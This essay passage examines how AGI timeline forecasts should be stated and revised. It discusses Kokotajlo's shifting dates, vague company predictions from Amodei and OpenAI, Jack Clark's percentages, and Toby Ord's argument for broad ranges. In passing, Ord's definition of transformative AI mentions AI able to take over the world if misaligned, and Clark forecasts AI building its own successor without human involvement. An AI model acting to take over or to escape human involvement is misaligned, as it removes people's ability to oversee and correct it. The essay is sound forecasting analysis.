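A forecaster's median date can move later without her having made a mistake, although some readers treat any later date as an admission of error. Suppose she assumes a constant hazard and her median is five years away. If a year passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median is still five years away, so the date is now a year later. Her probability of AGI by the original date has fallen from 50 to about 43 percent.

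She had no reason to lower the 50 percent in advance. At the start, there was a 13 percent chance that AGI would arrive within the year, which would raise her probability to 100 percent, and an 87 percent chance that it would not, which would lower her probability to 43 percent. Weighted by their chances, these average to the 50 percent she began with. The expected change in her probability was therefore zero, although by far the most likely outcome was that her date would move later.

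A long run of slips does count against her. If she has said "five years away" for ten years, she gave only a 25 percent chance to the event not happening in that time. After twenty years that chance falls to 6 percent, and an onlooker could fairly conclude that her hazard rate was too high.

The passage of time explains little of Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to December 2030. Only nine months had passed, and he presumably thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive in them. If he gave it a 5 percent chance, ruling out those months would have moved his median to the date by which he had previously given AGI a 52.5 percent chance of arriving, probably only a few months later. Most of the change came from his judgement that AI was progressing more slowly than he had expected. The moves in 2026 came from new evidence in the opposite direction.

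An uneventful year may also leave a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecasts, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But if AGI began to look further away, they said, their uncertainty might grow, because it would spread over more years in the late tail. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to have slowed by then, which would stretch the tail further.

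### Targets, possibilities and percentages

Leaders of AI companies tend to give a year and describe its probability in words, if at all. Forethought quotes two statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

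"Most likely" might mean a probability above 50 percent, or it might mean that these two years were likelier than any other two, which could be true at 30 percent. "Possibly" is compatible with both readings. The February statement is more useful because it gives two points on a probability curve, and the probability for 2030 must be high.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but says it would be better if the predictions were more precise and included intermediate ones that people could check along the way. It tries to define the predicted event precisely enough to test, and considers the prediction unlikely to come true.

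"As early as 2027" is a weaker claim still. It gives only the earliest date in a range, so someone who gives 2027 a 5 percent chance can use the phrase as honestly as someone who gives it 50 percent. In a headline, it can easily become a prediction of 2027.

Research on climate reports suggests that readers do not reliably infer the intended probability from such words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities they thought the panel's sentences expressed. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance above 90 percent, but people generally read it as considerably less. They also read "very unlikely" as more probable than the panel meant. Their interpretations improved when a numerical range appeared beside the words. If people read "almost certainly" in the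 same way, they will think Amodei was less sure about 2030 than he was.

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, without giving a probability of meeting it. A company may choose a target it expects to meet nine times in ten, or one it expects to miss but hopes will make people work faster. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI considers the date possible, but they probably can't infer much more.

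In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, interpolation puts his median around the end of August 2028. His figures also imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has a 43 percent chance of happening in 2028, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in 2028. Because Clark gave probabilities rather than a target, someone who disagrees with him can say which number is wrong.

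### The case for a broad range

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to show how little a single year conveys. He thinks most people should not have "short" or "long" timelines at all. He points out that intelligent, well-informed people have studied the question for years, drawing on different fields and kinds of evidence, and still disagree widely. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of these people understand the question better than she does. Many of the experts, including those known for early dates, also have broad ranges.

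Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. He gives it about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. If the chance of arrival were the same each year, a distribution with his median would reach 90 percent in about 40 years, so his late tail is unusually long.

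Ord suspects that much of the apparent disagreement comes from people emphasising different parts of similar curves. Those who hope for or fear early AI say it could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative commentators say ten or twenty years is more likely, and both claims are correct on Ord's curve.

Naming a single date also puts reputations at risk. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without upheaval, people will dismiss those who mentioned it, because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He wrote this before the November update, which made the authors' position harder to defend if that happens. A broad range would have needed much less revision during the year. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval in early 2026 began in 2027, so even when he later expected a breakthrough that year, the date was at the edge of his earlier range.

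Ord thinks a broad range of dates is no excuse for inaction. A minister who hears that AI might come in three years or thirty may plan only for the date she prefers. Ord compares her to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. She can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up either, since that will probably happen only when AI is about to arrive. Mowshowitz, who expects AI much sooner than Ord does, similarly advises making plans that work whether or not AI arrives in 2027.

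Readers who replied to the essay mostly accepted the broad range but disagreed about how to act on it. One thought that most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early arrival, because early scenarios are more dangerous and it is easier to plan for a world much like the present one. This reader gave the full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, and did not think that deferring to other experts should change those figures much. Ord agrees that governments and others should put extra weight on early arrival, but he worries that specialists in AI risk may already give it too much weight. He points out that training students or founding a new field of research takes years to produce results.

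Ord gives several examples of a transformative threshold, including AI that could take over from humanity, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. Another reader objected that these could arrive years apart and in any order, so each would need its own probability curve. Ord granted that the examples were vague and could happen at different times. But he wants to know how long people have to prepare, and he thinks a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99 percent of remote jobs, would leave forecasters arguing about the last 1 percent. His reply is reasonable for planning, but the vagueness makes his 20 percent hard to score.

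The most practical complaint was that ordinary people don't think in distributions. One reader had been telling friends "between 2030 and 2040", and most of them found it uselessly vague. Somebody else proposed giving the 25, 50 and 75 percent dates, as American colleges do with applicants' test scores, but the reader expected three numbers to confuse most people even more. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That gives people two dates instead of one but no percentages, and listeners will interpret "can't rule out" and "probably" differently.
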